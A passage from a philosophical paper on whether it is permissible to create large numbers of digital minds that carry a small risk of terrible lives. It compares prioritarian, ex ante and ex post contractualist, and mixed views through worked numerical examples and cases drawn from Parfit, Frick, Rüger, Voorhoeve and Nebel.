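In a later version of the argument, a parent has one healthy teenager, Cathy, who has an even chance of becoming disabled. The family must move permanently either to a city with specialist treatment or to a suburb where a healthy child would flourish. In the city, Cathy's welfare will be 60 if she stays healthy and 39 if she becomes disabled. In the suburb, it will be 70 or 30. Her expected welfare is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb, but an ex post prioritarian can prefer the city, because the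 nine units Cathy would gain there if disabled count for more than the ten she would lose if healthy. With the exponential function, an ex post prioritarian prefers the city at any *a* above about 0.0035.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve measure welfare so that the option with the higher expected welfare is the one a calm and fully informed person would prefer for Cathy's sake alone. The measure therefore already includes any reasonable caution on her behalf. A parent who chooses the suburb can tell Cathy, however things turn out, that she did her best for her with what she knew. If the parent instead had two children, one certain to be disabled and the other certain to be healthy, she could not say this to the disabled child, who had no chance of benefiting from the suburb. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, make the same point about a child who may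 gain or lose sight. Both possible futures are his, so it is appropriate to balance them from the standpoint of his interests. A prioritarian gives the same weights to gains and losses whether they fall on one person or on several.

Algander and Reisner summarize the claim about single-person cases as the view that maximizing expected utility is always permissible. The creator of the single mind may therefore go ahead. If the mind turned out to be miserable, she could tell it that it had had a 99.9% chance of a good life and that she had considered only its interests.

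One of several replies Parfit (2012) gives in *Another Defence of the Priority View* is that people may take risks for themselves that others should not take for them. He imagines an unconscious patient, Dick, who has an even chance of becoming severely or slightly disabled. His doctors can partly cure the severe condition or wholly cure the slight one, and the second would benefit him somewhat more. If Dick were awake and asked for the greater benefit, they should respect his wishes, but since they can't ask him, Parfit thinks it is reasonable for them to guard against the worse outcome.

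Parfit also argues that the presence of rivals cannot make the difference that Otsuka and Voorhoeve say it does. Suppose that Tom is equally likely to be badly off, at 10, or well off, at 80. Someone can either raise him to 20 if he is badly off or raise him to 91 if he is well off. Now add Ted, who is well off if Tom is badly off and badly off if Tom is well off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that the smaller benefit should then go to whoever is badly off. But Tom's own chances and possible gains and losses are the same with or without Ted. Parfit asks why, if Tom could justly complain about not being helped when Ted exists, the same complaint would fail when Ted does not. Otsuka and Voorhoeve can answer that when Ted exists, the larger benefit helps a well-off person at the expense of someone worse off. The two sides disagree about whether a complaint needs that kind of rival.

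Parfit tries to break the deadlock with two imaginary hells. In one, fifteen people each suffer a century of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer for a minute, which adds up to slightly more agony in total. He thinks the first is clearly worse, and that prioritarians can explain why but egalitarians cannot, because everyone within each hell is equally badly off. But someone could also explain it without priority, by holding that a century of agony is more than 67 million times as bad for the person who suffers it as a minute of agony, though it lasts only about 53 million times as long.

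Parfit gives some extra weight to people with poor expected welfare, as well as to those who end up badly off, to explain why gains and losses should weigh differently when they fall on different people. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept that this is an improvement, but point out that it will still sometimes lead a parent to choose against Cathy's interests when she is the only person affected. The paper *Prioritarianism* offers a different explanation, that autonomy matters when a choice affects one person but not when it trades off several people's interests. Neither this appeal to autonomy nor Parfit's helps much with a mind that doesn't exist yet, since there is nobody to consult. Its creator is in the same position as Dick's doctors while he is unconscious, which is where Parfit thinks caution is most appropriate.

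But Parfit's argument supports only a little of the caution needed to oppose creation. He chose cases in which the benefit to the badly off is only slightly smaller, so a prioritarian with *a* as low as 0.0014 agrees with him about Tom. At that level she strongly favors creating the mind, and she would need an *a* more than forty times as high to oppose it. Parfit shows that it can be reasonable to be cautious on someone's behalf, but not that it is reasonable to turn down a prospect worth 9.89 because of a one-in-a-thousand risk.

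Parfit also says that his prioritarian principles cannot be applied where different people would exist in different outcomes, and that such cases need other principles. His reply therefore does not apply to creating a digital mind unless someone extends it, and neither does Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection. Cathy will exist wherever her family moves, so a parent who plays safe may deprive her of a better life. A creator who plays safe by not creating a mind leaves no mind worse off, unless a mind that never exists can lose out by missing a good life. If it can't, nobody's interests count against the creator's caution, even if that caution would be excessive in a parent.

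## The ex ante case for creating minds with good prospects

Creating a single mind with the odds in the worked example gives it a prospect worth 9.89, and it is hard to see what complaint the mind could have about that gamble. Ex ante contractualists think creating a million such minds is no harder to justify. Some mind will almost certainly have a terrible life, but they think this gives nobody a complaint, because it makes no mind's own prospect worse.

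Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, developed the best-known version of ex ante contractualism. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, lists Aaron James and Rahul Kumar among its other defenders. Air travel shows what attracts them to it. Occasionally a part falls off an aircraft and injures someone on the ground who never flies. If that person's complaint counts in full, no single passenger has an equally strong complaint, and flying is wrong. James objects that under ex post contractualism complaints about death would always outweigh other complaints. Kumar argues that people have good reason to want what commercial aviation offers, so there must be some way to permit it. Ex ante contractualism can permit it because each person under the flight path bears only a tiny risk, like the risks people accept when they cycle to work.

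### From one child to a million

Frick's main argument starts from a single child in his vaccine case. Suppose we are choosing for Ann and care only about her. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* uses a scale on which a healthy life is worth 10. On that scale, her expected welfare is 8 with the vaccine that paralyses a leg and 9.99 with the one that carries a 0.1% risk of death, so we should give her the risky one.

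Ann's odds stay the same however many other children get the vaccine, so Frick concludes that choosing for a million children is just Ann's choice repeated a million times. Someone who picks the riskier vaccine can tell every child's family, including the families of those who die, that she did what was best for that child given what she knew. She could not say this to any family if she picked the paralysing vaccine. Rüger rejects the argument but admits he finds it very seductive.

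Frick contrasts the risky vaccine with another that is certain to save 999,000 children and certain to fail 1,000 identified children because of their genes. About as many children die either way, so an ex post contractualist is likely to be indifferent between the two. Frick thinks this indifference is a mistake, because nobody could tell the 1,000 that the second vaccine was in their interest.

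Like the children who get the risky vaccine, each of the million digital minds has a prospect that a guardian who cared only about that mind could accept, and the creator can truthfully say so to the thousand or so who end up miserable. The comparison is weaker because a digital mind would otherwise not exist. But to show that creation is permissible, an ex ante contractualist needs to show only that none of the minds has a complaint against it, not that it benefits them.

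Ex ante prioritarians reach the same verdict by another route. They apply the function *g* to each mind's expected welfare and not to each life it might have. With the exponential function from the worked example and *a* = 0.07, the ex post calculation gave each mind a value of −0.59. The ex ante calculation gives

1 − e^(−0.07 × 9.89) = about +0.50.

Raising *a* can never make this negative, because *g* is positive whenever expected welfare is positive. So an ex ante prioritarian never objects to creating minds with good prospects, however much priority she gives to the badly off. For the same reason, she avoids Otsuka and Voorhoeve's complaint about excessive caution on behalf of one person. She would move Cathy's family to the suburb, where Cathy's expected welfare is higher.

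### Minds with bad prospects

Both ex ante views object to some creation. Suppose the creator must make all million minds or none, and 5,000 of them will start from a damaged file. She has a list of their serial numbers. Each damaged mind has an independent 20% chance of a terrible life, and the other 995,000 are certain to have good ones. A damaged mind's expected welfare is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12.

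Each damaged mind therefore has a complaint of 12 against its creation. This is larger than the complaint of 10 that an uncreated mind might have about missing a good life, so an ex ante contractualist would not create the minds unless some existing person would lose at least 12 without them.

*Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp 2015) defends a stricter rule, also based on what people could consent to beforehand, under which regulators should permit a socially beneficial risk only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. Under this rule the damaged minds could block the project even if an existing person would lose 100. Morgan-Knapp suggests that regulators can help a risky activity pass by requiring stricter safety standards or by redirecting some of the benefits to those who would otherwise lose. In this case the creator could repair the file, or she could improve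 the damaged minds' good lives from +10 to +25, which would raise their expected welfare to zero.

An ex ante prioritarian thinks that creating one of the damaged minds makes things worse, but she adds the values up. At *a* = 0.05 or *a* = 0.07, the 995,000 good prospects far outweigh the 5,000 bad ones, so she would create the whole batch.

Now suppose the creator loses the list. Each of the million minds has a 0.5% chance of being damaged, so its risk of a terrible life is 0.5% × 20% = 0.1%, and its expected welfare is 9.89 again. No mind has a complaint any more, so an ex ante contractualist may go ahead. But the same 5,000 minds are still damaged, and the creator should still expect about 1,000 terrible lives.

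*On Ex Ante Contractualism* presses this point with a vaccine that will fail 1,000 children, where the authorities have lost the test results that identified them. Frick's view permits this vaccine but forbids one whose victims the authorities can name, and Rüger sees no relevant difference between the two. Frick does limit how far ignorance can excuse a risk. If a very expensive test would identify the doomed children, he says, the authorities can justify going ahead without it because there are limits on what they must spend to find out. So a creator could not escape the complaints by deleting the list of minds that will fare badly, or by refusing to run a cheap test that would restore it. But if the list is lost for good, Frick has to accept that losing it makes the project permissible. Steuwer avoids this result by discounting complaints for objective risk but not for the chooser's ignorance.

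### Horton's villain

The philosopher Joe Horton devised a harder test for ex ante contractualism. In Rüger's version, a villain has kidnapped a man and ten billion other people. We must choose whether he cuts off the man's hand or picks ten of the others at random and kills them. Each of the ten billion faces a one-in-a-billion risk of death, so each has a much weaker complaint than the man, who would be certain to lose his hand. An ex ante contractualist must therefore save the man's hand and let the villain kill ten people.

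Suppose a safety check would halve the risk of a terrible life for each of a million digital minds, from 0.1% to 0.05%. This would raise each mind's expected welfare by 0.055, but it would lower an engineer's welfare by 0.1, a hundredth of the value of a good life. Her complaint is stronger than any one mind's, and the minds' complaints can't be combined to outweigh it. The creator is therefore permitted to skip the check, and about 500 more minds would then have terrible lives.

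An ex ante prioritarian avoids both results because she adds up small changes in prospects. If losing a hand lowers the man's welfare from 10 to 8, the total expected loss to the ten billion is 50 times his, and at *a* = 0.05 the extra weight he gets for being worse off makes little difference. She also runs the safety check. Horton's villain is therefore a problem for people who measure complaints ex ante and refuse to add them up.

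Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that two beliefs many people hold are inconsistent. The first is that it is wrong to cure a great many headaches when we could save somebody's life instead. The second is that we may expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure that person's headache. But if we keep taking the tiny risk for one person after another, we will probably end up with many cured headaches and a death. Frick tries to keep both beliefs by treating a death that falls on someone at random differently from the death of a person we can name.

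Frick thinks other principles sometimes override ex ante contractualism. He imagines a miner, Jones, who will die unless we spend resources on rescuing him. We could instead use them to make the mine safer, lowering the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 future miners. Frick would save Jones, whose complaint is much stronger than any future miner's, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 future miners, the safety work would save about 20. Frick thinks that with enough future miners we ought to let Jones die, and that contractualists need other principles to explain why, such as a concern for how many lives are lost.

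This concession lets Frick save the ten people from the villain, and it would require a creator to run the safety check. But it also weakens the case for preferring his theory because, as Rüger points out in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, an ex post contractualist can make the same move. She could say that complaints count against the risky vaccine, but that a million paralysed legs are too great a loss to ignore. Rüger also doubts that a theory is worth much if its defenders bring in outside principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

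### Learning who the victims are

Horton's case is an especially clear illustration of Rüger's charge that an ex ante contractualist makes choices she knows she will regret. If we knew which ten people the villain would pick, any contractualist would sacrifice the man's hand, because each of the ten would have a complaint about certain death. The same is true of each of the about 2.8 × 10^93 groups he could pick, so Weak Stochastic Dominance requires us to sacrifice the hand even without knowing which group it will be.

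The case of the lost list shows how unstable the verdict can be. Ex ante contractualism forbids the creator to make the minds while she has the list, permits it when she doesn't, and would forbid it again if she then learned which minds were going to have terrible lives. Rüger describes similar reversals with people who may lose their legs or their lives, and quotes John Broome's remark that on such theories you "choose rightly, but it later turns out you chose wrongly".

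Ex ante prioritarians face the same charge only at some levels of priority. Suppose that exactly 1,000 of the million minds will have terrible lives. At *a* = 0.07, an ex ante prioritarian values the project at about +500,000 before she knows which minds these are. If she finds out, each mind's expected welfare becomes its actual welfare and the total falls to about −593,000, whichever minds they are. At *a* = 0.05, the total is positive both before and after she finds out.

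Frick denies that there is anything to regret, because uncertainty is part of the situation in which we choose. He made this reply to Rüger in conversation and defends it in *Uncertainty and Justifiability to Each Person*. Rüger compares this reply with what the philosopher Edward McClennen calls resolute choice. A resolute person makes a plan and sticks to it, even when she would now choose differently without it.

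Rüger agrees that uncertainty can affect what we ought to do, but he thinks it matters much less when we can foresee that one option will turn out clearly worse however the uncertainty resolves. In Horton's case, we already know that ten people will die under one option and that one person will lose a hand under the other. We just don't know who the ten will be.

Frick can answer that the names matter to a contractualist because she has to justify her choice to particular people, and what she can say to a victim depends on whether she knew that this person would lose. The judgment that we ought to save ten named people therefore need not settle what to do when we don't know who will lose. I think a contractualist should want to give this sort of answer, but it works much better for the vaccine than for the villain. The children who die had a 99.9% chance of gaining from the vaccine, whereas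 the ten people had no chance of gaining anything from the villain's lottery. The digital minds are more like the children, provided that a good life is a benefit to a mind that would otherwise not exist.

### What the creator must do later

Frick thinks it can be wrong to carry out a plan even if it was in everyone's interest at the start. Suppose a doctor holds a lottery among 100 paraplegic children. He will experiment on the ten who lose, knowing that they will die, and use what he learns to cure the other 90. Frick accepts that the lottery may be in every child's interest beforehand, but he thinks it would be wrong for the doctor to go through with the plan.

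To explain why, he proposes the *Decomposition Test*. Some plans have separate stages, each of which requires an act by a person or by a machine programmed to act in their place. Frick holds that we may adopt and carry out such a plan only if the act at each stage is justifiable to each person at the time. The doctor's plan fails because he will have to kill ten children he can identify, which he could not justify to them. The risky vaccine passes because nobody has to do anything more to the unlucky children after vaccinating them.

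Rüger agrees that the doctor should look ahead and refuse to hold the lottery. But he thinks we should look ahead in the same way in the villain case, even if nobody would have to act after we choose. Frick's test makes a moral difference depend on whether someone must act between the choice and the harm. This familiar kind of distinction explains the verdict on the doctor, but it does not answer the charge that an ex ante contractualist will sometimes wish she had chosen differently once she knows who the victims are.

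The test matters a great deal for digital minds because, unlike the effects of an injection, a digital mind's life continues only while a computer runs it. Somebody must keep that computer running or program it to keep itself running. Frick included programmed machines so that the doctor could not avoid responsibility by handing the experiment to a robot. For the same reason, a creator cannot treat a mind's suffering as merely a result of her original decision. If she can see that a particular mind is suffering terribly, keeping it running is a new act that she must justify to that mind.

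She can no longer discount its complaint to 0.1% of its strength. She may keep the mind running as it is only if somebody else has an equally strong complaint against stopping or changing it, such as a patient whose treatment depends on its work. A plan to create a million minds and run them all to the end, whatever happens to them, therefore fails the test, but a plan to watch over them and help those that suffer can pass.

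If the creator cannot tell which minds are suffering, every mind's prospects still look good to her, and she can justify running them all. But Frick's limit on excusable ignorance implies she must look for suffering if she reasonably can. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest how others might check on her. They think digital minds may need an equivalent of child protection services, since someone could secretly create and mistreat them on a private computer. An inspector could itself be a digital mind that reports any crime and then deletes its memory of everything else it saw.

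Inspections would have to be frequent. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a mind's subjective time is proportional to its computer's speed, so a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would live through a year in under nine hours.

Early detection can make the worst life less bad. If a terrible life's misery builds up evenly and the creator stops it a tenth of the way through, the mind's lifetime welfare is −10 instead of −100. Each mind's expected welfare rises only from 9.89 to 9.98, which makes little difference to an ex ante contractualist who already approves of creation. For an ex post contractualist, however, the strongest complaint against creating the minds falls from 100 to 10, so the creator may make any number of them if anyone alive would lose 10 without them.

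### Compensating the minds that fare badly

Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why the victims of a permissible risk are owed compensation. He discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm when a piece of an aircraft falls on him. Jeb is one of ten million people under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury. Kumar thinks that people in Jeb's position could accept air travel if the airlines took due care and anyone they injured had a claim to compensation.

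Endörfer asks how an ex ante contractualist could insist on compensation of that kind. One scheme pays $500,000 to each person who is hurt, which he assumes would fully make up for the injury. Another pays 50 cents to everyone at risk and nothing more to those who are hurt. Beforehand, each scheme is worth 50 cents to each person, so nobody can reasonably reject one in favor of the other. If the second scheme paid a dollar, everyone would have reason to prefer it. But it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already been paid his dollar.

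One reply Endörfer considers is that ex ante contractualists might accept a separate duty to help people in serious need. He argues that if this duty requires only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be, and refusing him more is callous. If it requires full compensation, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, because no victim will be left with a strong complaint. Ex ante contractualism then loses one of its main advantages, that it forbids fewer ordinary activities than the ex post view.

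Another reply is that people fear ending up injured and uncompensated, or dislike risk and would rather be insured. Endörfer thinks a somewhat larger payment to everyone would make up for this, because the risk is so small.

The objection also applies to the million minds. The creator could promise 100 extra units of welfare to each mind whose life turns out terrible, or give every mind an extra 0.1 at the outset. Each mind's expected welfare is 9.99 under both schemes. Giving every mind 0.2 instead raises this to 10.09, so an ex ante contractualist must prefer it to the promise, even though it leaves about a thousand minds almost as miserable as before.

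I think the Decomposition Test gives Frick a better reply than those Endörfer considers. If the creator refuses to help a mind in misery, she does so later, when she knows which mind she is refusing. If help would cost others little, she can't justify the refusal to that mind by pointing out that it once had good prospects or an extra 0.2. The test would have to cover refusals as well as harmful acts. The second half of Endörfer's dilemma would also remain, because the more fully the creator must help the victims, the less an ex post contractualist has to object to. That should worry someone who defends the ex ante view because it is more permissive, but it should worry a creator much less.

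How much anyone could do for a miserable digital mind is uncertain. Switching it off would end its suffering but leave it with a life that was bad overall. Pausing it would keep other options open. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving copies of early AI systems, which may have to live under strict safety controls, so that people can compensate them when that is safer. A creator could likewise save a suffering mind, find out what was wrong, and run it again in better conditions. But if the creator instead went back to a copy saved before the suffering began, the happy life might belong to a different individual and do nothing for the one who suffered.

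Endörfer uses Robert Nozick's standard, on which full compensation leaves someone no worse off than they would have been without the act. A mind at −100 that would otherwise not have existed would need 100 units of good life to get back to 0. At the rate in the worked example, this would take ten ordinary good lifetimes. About a thousand minds would need this compensation, so the creator would have to set aside enough computing power for 10,000 extra lifetimes, or about 1% of what she needs for the million minds. If she could guarantee this, and if later happiness made up for the misery, no mind would have a complaint against its creation, even ex post.

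## Views that count both prospects and outcomes

An ex post contractualist must refuse some gambles that everyone affected would take, and an ex ante contractualist must make some choices that she knows she will regret once she learns who the victims are. Several philosophers have tried to avoid both results by giving weight to both people's prospects and how their lives turn out.

### Complaints about living under a risk

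Suikkanen calls his view risk-acknowledging ex post contractualism. It keeps the ex post view and adds complaints about being exposed to risk. In an example he borrows from James Lenman, Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object that Jones exposed him to a serious risk. If it fires, there are two objections, the death and the risk. Scanlon doesn't let different people combine their complaints, but he does let one person's complaints reinforce each other, so Suikkanen adds the two together.

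In Frick's vaccine case, a child who gets the paralysing vaccine can complain about a paralysed leg and a 100% risk of it. A child who dies after the riskier vaccine can complain about death and a 0.1% risk of it. Suikkanen points out that if complaints about risk carry enough weight, the paralysed child's combined complaint is stronger, and the authorities should choose the riskier vaccine.

Suikkanen doesn't say how much weight complaints about risk would need, but Rüger's scale, on which a healthy life is worth 10, a life with one leg 8 and death 0, allows an estimate. Suppose a complaint about a risk equals the expected loss multiplied by some weight *k*. The paralysed child's total complaint is then 2 + 2*k* and the dead child's is 10 + 0.01*k*, so the paralysed child's is larger only if *k* is above about 4. At that weight, Smith's complaint about a one-in-six risk of death is two-thirds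 as strong as a complaint about death itself, although Suikkanen allows that we might think it much weaker.

A weight of 4 also brings back the ex ante contractualist's regret. Suppose exactly 1,000 children will die from the riskier vaccine. The authorities should use it while nobody knows who those children are. Once the children are identified, each faces certain death and has a complaint of 10 + 10*k*, which is larger than 2 + 2*k* at any weight. So the authorities can foresee that they will want to reverse their decision whoever the victims are, which violates Weak Stochastic Dominance. A weight below 4 avoids this, but the authorities must then refuse the vaccine that every child has reason to prefer, which violates Weak Ex Ante Pareto instead.

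Suikkanen says that for any view about when to favor a larger group, some version of his theory matches it, because we can choose how much weight to give risks. He treats this as an advantage. It also means that we can't use the theory to decide a disputed case until we have chosen the weight, and we would probably choose it by looking at the verdicts it leads to.

Suikkanen has a reply to Frick's mining case, in which ex ante contractualists needed outside principles to explain why we should sometimes let the trapped miner die. When safety work would protect only 100 future miners, Suikkanen thinks the trapped man has the stronger complaint, since he loses his life and also discovers that he can't rely on other people's assurances of help. When it would protect a million, Suikkanen thinks the future victims can answer that a rule of always putting rescue first exposed them to a serious risk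 throughout their lives. Each miner's risk falls from 3% to 1% in both cases, so the number of miners matters only because a rule that neglects large groups will endanger each person more often.

For digital minds, the extra complaint tends to strengthen the veto. A mind with a terrible life can complain about that life and about the 0.1% risk of it, for a total of 100 + 0.1*k*. The children in the vaccine case faced a worse risk under the alternative, but the minds face no risk if they are never created. Only people who already exist could have a complaint about risk if the minds are not created. If a patient is certain to lose 50 without the minds, her total is 50 + 50*k*, and a *k* slightly above 1 is enough to permit creating any number of minds. If each of 1,000 people has a 10% risk of losing 50, those who lose each have a total of 50 + 5*k*, and *k* must exceed about 10 to permit creation.

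### Judging by prospects when nobody's interests conflict

Alec Walen divides the cases instead of adding up the complaints. According to Rüger, Walen thinks we should normally judge by outcomes, but may judge by prospects in "conflict-free" cases, where everyone affected should want the same choice given what they know and could readily find out. In a known-conflict case, the chooser or the people affected can tell, by name or by description, who has which of the competing claims. This view supports the verdicts most people want, that we should use the riskier vaccine and should sacrifice one man's hand to save the ten people whom Horton's villain would kill at random.

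Rüger objects that hiding or revealing who is in which group turns one kind of case into the other. Suppose we must expose either a million people to a 99.99% risk of losing a leg or 10,000 other people to a 10% risk of death. The two groups have opposed interests, so Walen would judge by outcomes and protect the 10,000. But suppose nobody knows who belongs to which group. Everyone then has about a 1% chance of being in the smaller group, so each person faces about a 99% risk of losing a leg under one option and a 0.1% risk of death under the other, and should prefer the risk of death. Walen would have us choose that option, then change our minds if we learned who was in which group. Rüger can't see why learning this should matter so much, particularly since we could imagine an earlier time when nobody in the original case knew their group either.

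Walen also defends the exception on the grounds that people have the authority to waive complaints about how things turn out, as patients do when they consent to an operation knowing the risks. Where a gamble is in everyone's interest, he thinks we may proceed as if they had all waived their complaints. Rüger finds this more promising but argues that it supports an ex post theory combined with respect for people's freedom to take their own risks, rather than a mixed theory of complaints.

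Whether Walen's exception covers the creation of digital minds depends partly on whether anyone else has something at stake. If only the million minds do, and if minds nobody has created can have prospects, each has a prospect of 9.89 and the case looks conflict-free, so the creator may go ahead. But suppose a technician would lose 0.1 because of the project. Her interests conflict with the minds', so the creator must judge by outcomes, and the strongest complaint against creation is then the worst-off mind's complaint of 100. The technician's trivial loss therefore gives the minds a veto they would not otherwise have. Nearly every real project makes someone worse off in some way, so on this reading Walen's exception would hardly ever apply to digital minds.

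Walen could say that the minds' waiver still holds among themselves, whatever the technician stands to lose. That seems sensible, but he would then have to judge some complaints by prospects and others by outcomes within a single case. The waiver is also weaker for digital minds than for patients, because a surgeon can usually ask for consent, whereas a creator can only guess what a mind would have agreed to and has an interest in the answer.

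### A mixture for people who may never exist

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey designed their 2016 view for choices that affect who will exist. In their main case, either Ann or Bob will be born, with equal chances. One option gives whoever is born a welfare of 60. The other gives Ann 40 if she is born and Bob 80 if he is. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think we should choose the guaranteed 60, since the benefit to Ann would start from a lower level than the benefit to Bob.

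Egalitarians have trouble explaining this because Ann and Bob will never both exist, so neither can be worse off than the other. Ex post prioritarians can explain it, but they would be equally cautious if both futures belonged to Ann. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey object to treating the two cases alike, for the reason Cathy's case illustrated.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's solution is to measure what each person gets by a mixture of her final welfare and her conditional expected welfare, which is the welfare she could expect if she came to exist. They argue that each part matters in itself. Suppose two people, Edie and Fred, can both have 60, or a coin toss can give one of them 40 and the other 80. Each has an expected welfare of 60 either way, but Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think we should obviously choose equality, so they conclude that outcomes must count. They think prospects must count too, because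 prospects determine whether we can justify a choice to someone as being for her sake. They give more weight to outcomes than to prospects, and let each further unit of conditional expected welfare add less than the one before.

To work the case of Ann and Bob, we can take the mixture to be final welfare plus the square root of conditional expected welfare, which is the formula Nebel uses for illustration. The guaranteed option gives

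60 + √60 = 67.75.

The other option gives 40 + √40 = 46.32 if Ann is born and 80 + √80 = 88.94 if Bob is, for an average of 67.63. With this formula, the guaranteed option ranks only slightly higher, and giving Bob about 80.2 instead of 80 would reverse the ranking. If both futures were Ann's, her conditional expected welfare would be 60 under either option, and the two would tie.

When more than one person exists, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey also count inequality among them. They replace each unequal outcome with an equally good one in which everyone has the same welfare. For example, Arnaldur having 40 and Bea having 80 might be as good as both having 50. They then choose the option with the highest expected value on this measure. They would therefore sacrifice more welfare to make two people equally well off if both will exist than if only one will. Prioritarians can't draw this distinction,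 since they ignore how one person fares compared with another.

### Nebel's objections

Nebel's main objection to the mixture is that it can recommend making things worse whatever happens. In the example, a doctor's patient will have one child. There is a 55% chance that the patient has a rare condition, in which case the child will be Cat, whose welfare will be 1. Otherwise the child will be Dan, whose welfare will be 81. The doctor could intervene so that Cat is born either way, but the procedure lowers the child's welfare by one unit, to 0 if the patient has the condition and 80 if she doesn't. Nebel thinks the doctor clearly should do nothing.

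| | Mother has the condition (55%) | Mother does not (45%) | Expected value of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Cat: 1 + √1 = 2 | Dan: 81 + √81 = 90 | 41.6 |
| Intervene | Cat: 0 + √36 = 6 | Cat: 80 + √36 = 86 | 42.0 |

The mixture favors intervening, because Cat's conditional expected welfare rises from 1 to 36. But if the mother has the condition, the intervention leaves Cat worse off and affects nobody else. If she doesn't, it creates Cat with welfare 80 instead of Dan with welfare 81.

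Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey could say that Cat's better prospects make the outcome better for her even though her life goes worse. Nebel finds this hard to believe. It would mean that someone who secretly bought you losing lottery tickets had improved your situation, and that a miserable life could be a good one if the odds had once been favorable. For example, on the square-root formula, a digital mind with a prospect of 9.89 whose life turns out to be worth −2 would count as having received +1.1.

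In a second version, the patient has twins, and the other child, Eve, will have the same welfare as Cat or Dan would have if the doctor did nothing. The twins are then certain to be equally well off if the doctor does nothing. The mixture can still favor intervening and leaving one of them slightly worse off, because Eve's prospects were better than Cat's. Nebel sees nothing unfair in unequal prospects when the outcome is certain to be equal.

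His alternative, *person-affecting prioritarianism*, gives someone a complaint only if she would have fared better under another option and the choice failed to maximize her conditional expected welfare. A complaint is stronger the more she lost and the worse off she is. We should choose the option with the weakest complaints, discounted by the probability that they arise. If nobody would have a complaint, we should choose whatever is impartially best. Ann could complain about the option that might leave her with 40, because it was never in her interest. If both futures were hers, she could not complain about a gamble with higher expected welfare.

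For digital minds, this removes the veto almost by definition. A mind exists only if it is created, so creating it always maximizes its conditional expected welfare, however low that is. Even the 5,000 minds from the damaged file would have no complaint. But Nebel notes in a footnote that someone who shares his view could add a separate complaint against being brought into existence with a life not worth living. If that complaint depended only on how the life turned out, it would restore the veto in a strong form. Nebel holds that those who never exist can't complain, so no mind would have an opposing complaint to offset even a small chance of a terrible life. Most of what his view implies about creating minds therefore depends on whether this complaint is added.

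### Equality among everyone who might exist

Voorhoeve (2021), in *Equality for Prospective People*, revises the earlier view and defends it against Nebel. He now thinks it was wrong to limit equality to people who will both exist. On the revised view, if Ann's prospects are much worse than Bob's, that is itself unfair, even though only one of them will be born. He argues that we should make the world equally welcoming to whoever might arrive. He weights each person's prospects in proportion to her chance of existing, so a gap matters less if the possible person with poor prospects is very unlikely to be born.

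In reply to Nebel, Voorhoeve denies that an outcome must be better if it is better for everyone who exists in it, because an outcome also includes how fairly we treated people when we chose. He compares this to drawing lots to decide which of two patients gets a kidney. The draw takes time, so both might suffer more pain than if we had given the kidney to the first patient, but the result could still be better overall because the chances were fair. The comparison is only partly convincing, because both patients exist and need the kidney, and the one who loses has a rival who received it. But when Cat is born with a welfare of 1, there is no Dan who did better at her expense.

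Voorhoeve also thinks Nebel's own view ignores unfair prospects. Suppose either Dylan or Ed will be born, with equal chances. One option gives Dylan 90 and Ed 30, and the other gives each of them slightly less than 60. Suppose also that our choice affects which child is born in which circumstances, so that whoever is born would not have existed under the other option. On Nebel's view, neither child then has a complaint, and we should choose the first option, as if both lives were possible futures of one person. Voorhoeve objects that, since either child would have 30 if we did nothing, we would be reserving all the benefit for Dylan when we could have shared it with little loss. He adds that Nebel's rankings can be inconsistent across sets of options, because whether someone has a complaint depends on the alternatives.

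A view that mixes prospects and outcomes this way still has the problems of the pure views. If the coin toss gave Edie and Fred 41 and 81 instead of 40 and 80, each would expect 61, but an egalitarian who cares enough about inequality would still impose 60 on them both. This violates Weak Ex Ante Pareto. Nebel's case shows that the mixture also conflicts with dominance if we judge outcomes by how people actually fare. Voorhoeve avoids the conflict by counting past prospects as part of the outcome, but a critic who thinks that only welfare matters will say it was a mistake to give prospects weight in the first place. The mixture does make each problem smaller, since it rules out a gamble only when the inequality is large compared with the gain, and allows a worse life only when the loss is small.

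### What the mixture would imply for creating minds

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016) assume that the number of people is fixed and that every possible life is worth living. Voorhoeve (2021) keeps both assumptions and sets aside objections by the philosopher Toby Handfield that mainly concern cases where they don't hold. Neither assumption holds in the choice between creating a million digital minds and creating none, so the arguments about Ann and Bob do not by themselves support extending the view to that choice.

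The formulas divide by the number of people who exist, so they are undefined for an option under which nobody exists. If we include people already alive, the formulas behave like an average, so they imply that adding minds with guaranteed good lives at +10 to a population at +60 makes the outcome worse.

One possible extension is to find the equal level of welfare that would be as good as the actual outcome, multiply it by the number of minds, and count creating none as 0. Using the exponential function from the prioritarian calculation with *a* = 0.07, and treating the minds as the only ones affected, the two versions give these results:

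| Minds created | Value per mind, 2016 view (square-root formula) | Value per mind, 2021 view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +13.0 | +19.8 |
| 100 | +8.8 | +15.6 |
| 1,000 | +0.2 | +6.9 |
| 10,000 | −3.2 | +3.6 |
| 1,000,000 | −3.5 | +3.2 |

The value falls as the number of minds rises because a single mind has no one to be unequal to, while a large group will almost certainly contain a few minds far below the rest. With *a* = 0.07, an ex post prioritarian opposes creating even one mind. On the 2016 view, the creator may make one, the total value is highest at a few hundred, and the project becomes impermissible somewhat above 1,000. The worst-off minds' influence grows with the number of minds, but they have no veto, since a smaller *a* would let the creator make all million.

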